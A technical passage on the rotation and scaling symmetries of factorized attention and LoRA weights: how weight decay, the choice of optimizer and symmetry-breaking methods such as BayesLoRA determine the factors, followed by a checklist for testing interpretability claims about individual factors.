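Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) prove this in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* and show that Δ is zero at every stationary point of a loss with such a penalty. With learning rate η, weight decay alone multiplies Δ by about e^(−2ηλT) over T steps. This factor is 0.0025 for 100,000 steps with η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, but 0.99 for a fine-tuning run of 5,000 steps with η = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.01. Long pretraining can therefore nearly erase the initial imbalance, while a short fine-tuning run barely changes it.

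*Claim.* Suppose full-rank factors B and A satisfy BᵀB = AAᵀ, and let UΣVᵀ be a singular value decomposition of BA. Then B = UΣ^½O and A = OᵀΣ^½Vᵀ for some O in O(r).

*Proof.* Write the common matrix BᵀB = AAᵀ as OᵀDO, with D diagonal and O in O(r). Define U = BOᵀD^(−½) and V = AᵀOᵀD^(−½). Then UᵀU = VᵀV = I, and BA = UD^½OOᵀD^½Vᵀ = UDVᵀ. This is a singular value decomposition, so D = Σ. ∎

In a balanced head, each factor's singular values are the square roots of the product's. If a few directions dominate the key matrix, the same directions therefore dominate the QK matrix even more strongly. This need not hold in an unbalanced head.

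The columns of B remain ambiguous, because O can be any rotation. A balanced version of the small example has (1.73, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) as both the columns of B and the rows of A. Rotating the inner dimension by 45 degrees turns the columns into (1.22, 0.71, 0) and (−1.22, 0.71, 0). The cosine between the columns changes from 0 to −0.5, but the factors stay balanced and the weight decay penalty stays the same.

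Weight decay also affects the function. For a given product, the smallest possible value of (‖B‖_F² + ‖A‖_F²)/2 is the sum of the product's singular values, and balanced factors reach it. The penalty therefore pushes weak singular values to zero. In a linear model with inputs of equal variance in every direction, Kobayashi and colleagues show that the penalty lowers each target singular value by λ and sets those no greater than λ to zero. Target values of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 become 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0 when λ = 0.4. Weight decay on a single unfactorized matrix would shrink all five by the same proportion. The low rank of a trained product is a real property of the function, but it may come from the penalty rather than the task.

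In small transformers trained with AdamW, Kobayashi and colleagues saw the imbalance disappear faster with stronger weight decay, although their exact law does not cover that optimizer. In the first head of each layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they found that matching rows of W_Q and W_K mostly had similar lengths, as did matching rows of W_V and columns of W_O. Across all heads, the penalty on the factors nearly equaled the sum of the product's singular values, as expected for balanced factors.

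The law explains only part of this balance for queries and keys. Because Llama 2 uses rotary encoding, the derivation covers just one number per frequency plane, the difference between the squared norms of the plane's query rows and key rows.

### What this means for LoRA

A LoRA adapter starts with B = 0 and a random A₀, so its imbalance is −A₀A₀ᵀ. Under gradient flow without weight decay,

AAᵀ = BᵀB + A₀A₀ᵀ.

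When r is much smaller than the input dimension k, the rows of A₀ are nearly perpendicular and equally long, which makes A₀A₀ᵀ close to cI for some number c. For Gaussian entries with r = 8 and k = 4,096, its eigenvalues typically stay within about 9 percent of c. Treating it as exactly cI, the argument used for balanced factors shows that a singular value σ of the product splits into β from B and √(β² + c) from A, with

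σ = β√(β² + c).

For c = 1 this gives the following values.

| Singular value of BA | From B | From A | Each factor, if balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 1.88 | 1.73 |

While the update is small, B has almost the same singular values as the product, up to the constant √c, and A still looks like random noise. An analyst who examined only A might conclude that the adapter uses all r directions equally. B alone would give nearly the right strengths and output directions, but only because the initialization is known.

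Rotating the inner dimension at the start of gradient descent rotates every later pair of factors in the same way. If A₀ has independent Gaussian entries of equal variance, a rotated A₀ is exactly as likely as the original. Every rotation of the final factors is then equally likely too, so the order and mixing of the components in the columns of B are arbitrary and depend on the random seed. This remains true with finite steps, ordinary momentum and weight decay.

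The starting factors can still affect which product training reaches. Cesista and colleagues note that AdamW runs starting from the same product often diverge when their factors differ in scale. They also note that applying weight decay to each factor multiplies the product by (1 − ηλ)² per step, about twice the decay from applying it to the product directly.

### Optimizers and penalties that prefer certain axes

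Adam rescales the gradient of each weight separately, so its steps depend on the axes used to store the inner dimension. The simplest such optimizer uses only the sign of each gradient entry. For the gradient (3, 1) of one row of B, its step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the inner dimension by 45 degrees, take the step there and rotate back, the step becomes proportional to (1.41, 0). The two steps point 45 degrees apart and change the product differently. The only rotations and reflections that leave this rule unaffected are those that reorder the axes or flip their signs.

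*Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (Sabanayagam and Lucey, 2026) makes an additional assumption to keep the factors balanced under Adam and sign descent, which is that the factors are diagonal in the stored coordinates. A randomly initialized adapter does not satisfy this assumption.

Training can favor certain axes without making them meaningful. In the residual networks that Jeong and colleagues trained without activation functions, 38 to 86 percent of the length of Adam's updates came from weight changes that had no effect on the network's function, although the gradient has no component along those changes. The resulting drift through equivalent sets of weights erased the alignment between layers that the gradients would otherwise have produced.

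A sparsity penalty is a more direct way to select axes. Yao and colleagues note that penalizing each hidden coordinate determines a learned dictionary up to reordering and sign changes. For factor weights, one could penalize the sum of the absolute entries. This sum is 5.46 for the balanced pair above and 7.73 after the 45-degree rotation, so the penalty favors the original columns, while weight decay is the same for both. But the penalty selects columns that are sparse in the layer's outer coordinates, which may have no special meaning either. Rotating the residual stream would change which components it selects.

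*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) instead builds a preferred direction into each attention head. The method adds random query and value biases that change with every training batch. The query biases have a fixed mean vector b. Because b is not trained, the model cannot rotate it. Each key k gets an extra factor of e^(b·k) in the attention calculation, so the head can learn to favor certain tokens by aligning their keys with b.

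The researchers tested this in GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters. In models trained with the Energy Conserving Descent optimizer, the best-aligned tokens had an average cosine of 0.73 with b, compared with 0.49 without the biases. One head in the first layer favored words that often begin sentences, such as "Considering" and "Given", and suppressed word fragments. Words that begin sentences were more common among favored tokens than suppressed ones in all 12 models where they compared the two.

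The dot product b·k is safer to interpret than the cosine between b and k. Applying any G with Gᵀb = b to the finished model's query and key factors preserves its attention and b·k, but can change the lengths of the keys and therefore their cosines with b. The method can also make the model worse. The best validation loss rose from 3.38 to 3.53 with AdamW, although it fell from 3.93 to 3.35 with Energy Conserving Descent. Each condition had only two seeds.

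### Learning components with BayesLoRA

*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (Doyle, Hu et al., 2025) selects components by adding noise to them. Its method, BayesLoRA, learns an average value for each adapter weight and one noise level αᵢ for each component, which consists of column i of B and row i of A. The training is variational, with an objective that rewards noise as well as accuracy. Components that the task hardly needs become noisy, and BayesLoRA removes those with log αᵢ above 4.

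Noise breaks the symmetry because mixing two components with different noise levels generally correlates their noise, which the method does not allow. Doyle and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which every weight of component i has noise variance dᵢ. Let D be the diagonal matrix of these variances.

1. Replacing (B, A) by (BG, G⁻¹A) changes the noise covariance across components to GᵀDG for B and to G⁻¹DG⁻ᵀ for A.
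2. The method requires both to equal the same diagonal matrix. Setting them equal gives MDM = D, where M = GGᵀ.
3. It follows that (D^½MD^½)² = D². Positive definite matrices have only one positive definite square root, so D^½MD^½ = D and M = I. Hence G is in O(r).
4. If the variances are all different, GᵀDG is diagonal only when G reorders components and changes signs.

BayesLoRA uses noise proportional to each weight, so one can still multiply a column of B by a number and divide the matching row of A by it without changing αᵢ or the component's contribution to the product. The theorem establishes how much freedom remains, but not whether the selected components are useful.

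To test that, Doyle and colleagues took adapters for two language tasks, classifying the sentiment of a sentence and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They added up each adapter's components in order of increasing noise and measured how quickly the sum accounted for the full product. The singular value decomposition gives the fastest possible rise. BayesLoRA's order approached that limit much faster than random orderings of the same components did, with little variation between seeds.

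Learned noise levels therefore track the strength of components. But the test only reorders the components without mixing them, so it is weak evidence that BayesLoRA found special axes. Sorting an ordinary adapter's components by size could also beat a random order. A better control would apply random rotations to the balanced factors of the same product and sort the resulting components by size.

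In the balanced example, keeping the larger of the two original components leaves out 10 percent of the product's squared norm. After the 45-degree rotation, both components are the same size, and keeping either one leaves out 40 percent. If BayesLoRA's components did better than those from random rotations, the advantage would have to come from the axes as well as the order.

The number of components kept also depends on the starting rank. On a test of grammatical acceptability, BayesLoRA kept 63 percent of the components at both rank 8 and rank 16, which is about 5 components and 10 components. Doyle and colleagues attribute the constant share to the structure of the task, but a task with a fixed number of relevant directions should give the same count at both ranks.

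### The trained weights are also a fact

Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a model's trained weights is a fact about the model, even if other weights would compute the same function. But they argue that this fact concerns the weights together with the procedure that produced them. Before attributing it to anything more general than that training run, one has to show that it is stable across seeds and runs.

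Some claims need no such generalization. Storing a particular adapter at low precision requires knowing how large the entries of its stored factors are, and further training with AdamW starts from those factors. Raw factors can also help predict properties of adapters trained with the same recipe, as the earlier experiments showed for test accuracy. None of these uses requires each column to have a meaning.

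A pattern can be stable across seeds without being learned. Weight decay balances factors in every sufficiently long run, and the A factor of a lightly trained adapter has nearly equal singular values for every seed, but both patterns come from the training recipe. It therefore helps to compute the same statistic on the initial weights and, if possible, on a model trained with shuffled labels.

### Checking a claim about a factor

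A claim based on an individual factor should pass through these steps:

1. **State the rule that fixes the factors.** If they are the trained factors, give the initialization, optimizer, weight decay and any later rescaling. If they are a canonical form computed from the product, the claim is about the product and about the rule's conventions.
2. **Apply a random gauge transformation and repeat the reading.** Draw G from the layer's full group and confirm that the outputs stay the same. For a canonical form, apply G before recomputing it. If the reading changes, balance the factors and try rotations alone, which shows whether relative scale was the only problem.
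3. **Repeat the reading across seeds.** Vary the initial weights and the order of the training data separately. Match components before comparing them, since their order and signs are arbitrary. A suitable similarity is the cosine between their contributions to the product, which equals the cosine between the two columns of B times the cosine between the two rows of A. Choosing the best matches raises the similarity even for unrelated components, so use randomly rotated balanced factors from the same runs as a baseline.
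4. **State what the claim concerns.** The two tests give four possible results.

| After a random gauge transformation | Across seeds | What the reading describes |
|---|---|---|
| same | same | the function, in a way the training recipe reproduces |
| same | different | the function of this particular network |
| different | same | the factors that the training recipe tends to produce |
| different | different | the stored factors of this run |

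Suppose an analyst finds that column 3 of an adapter's B promotes legal terms. If the list of words it promotes changes under a random G, the network's function does not determine that column. If matched columns in ten other runs also promote legal terms, and more consistently than the rotated baseline, the analyst can say that this training recipe tends to produce a legal component. Otherwise, the analyst can still check whether legal terms appear in the word lists of the product's singular directions.
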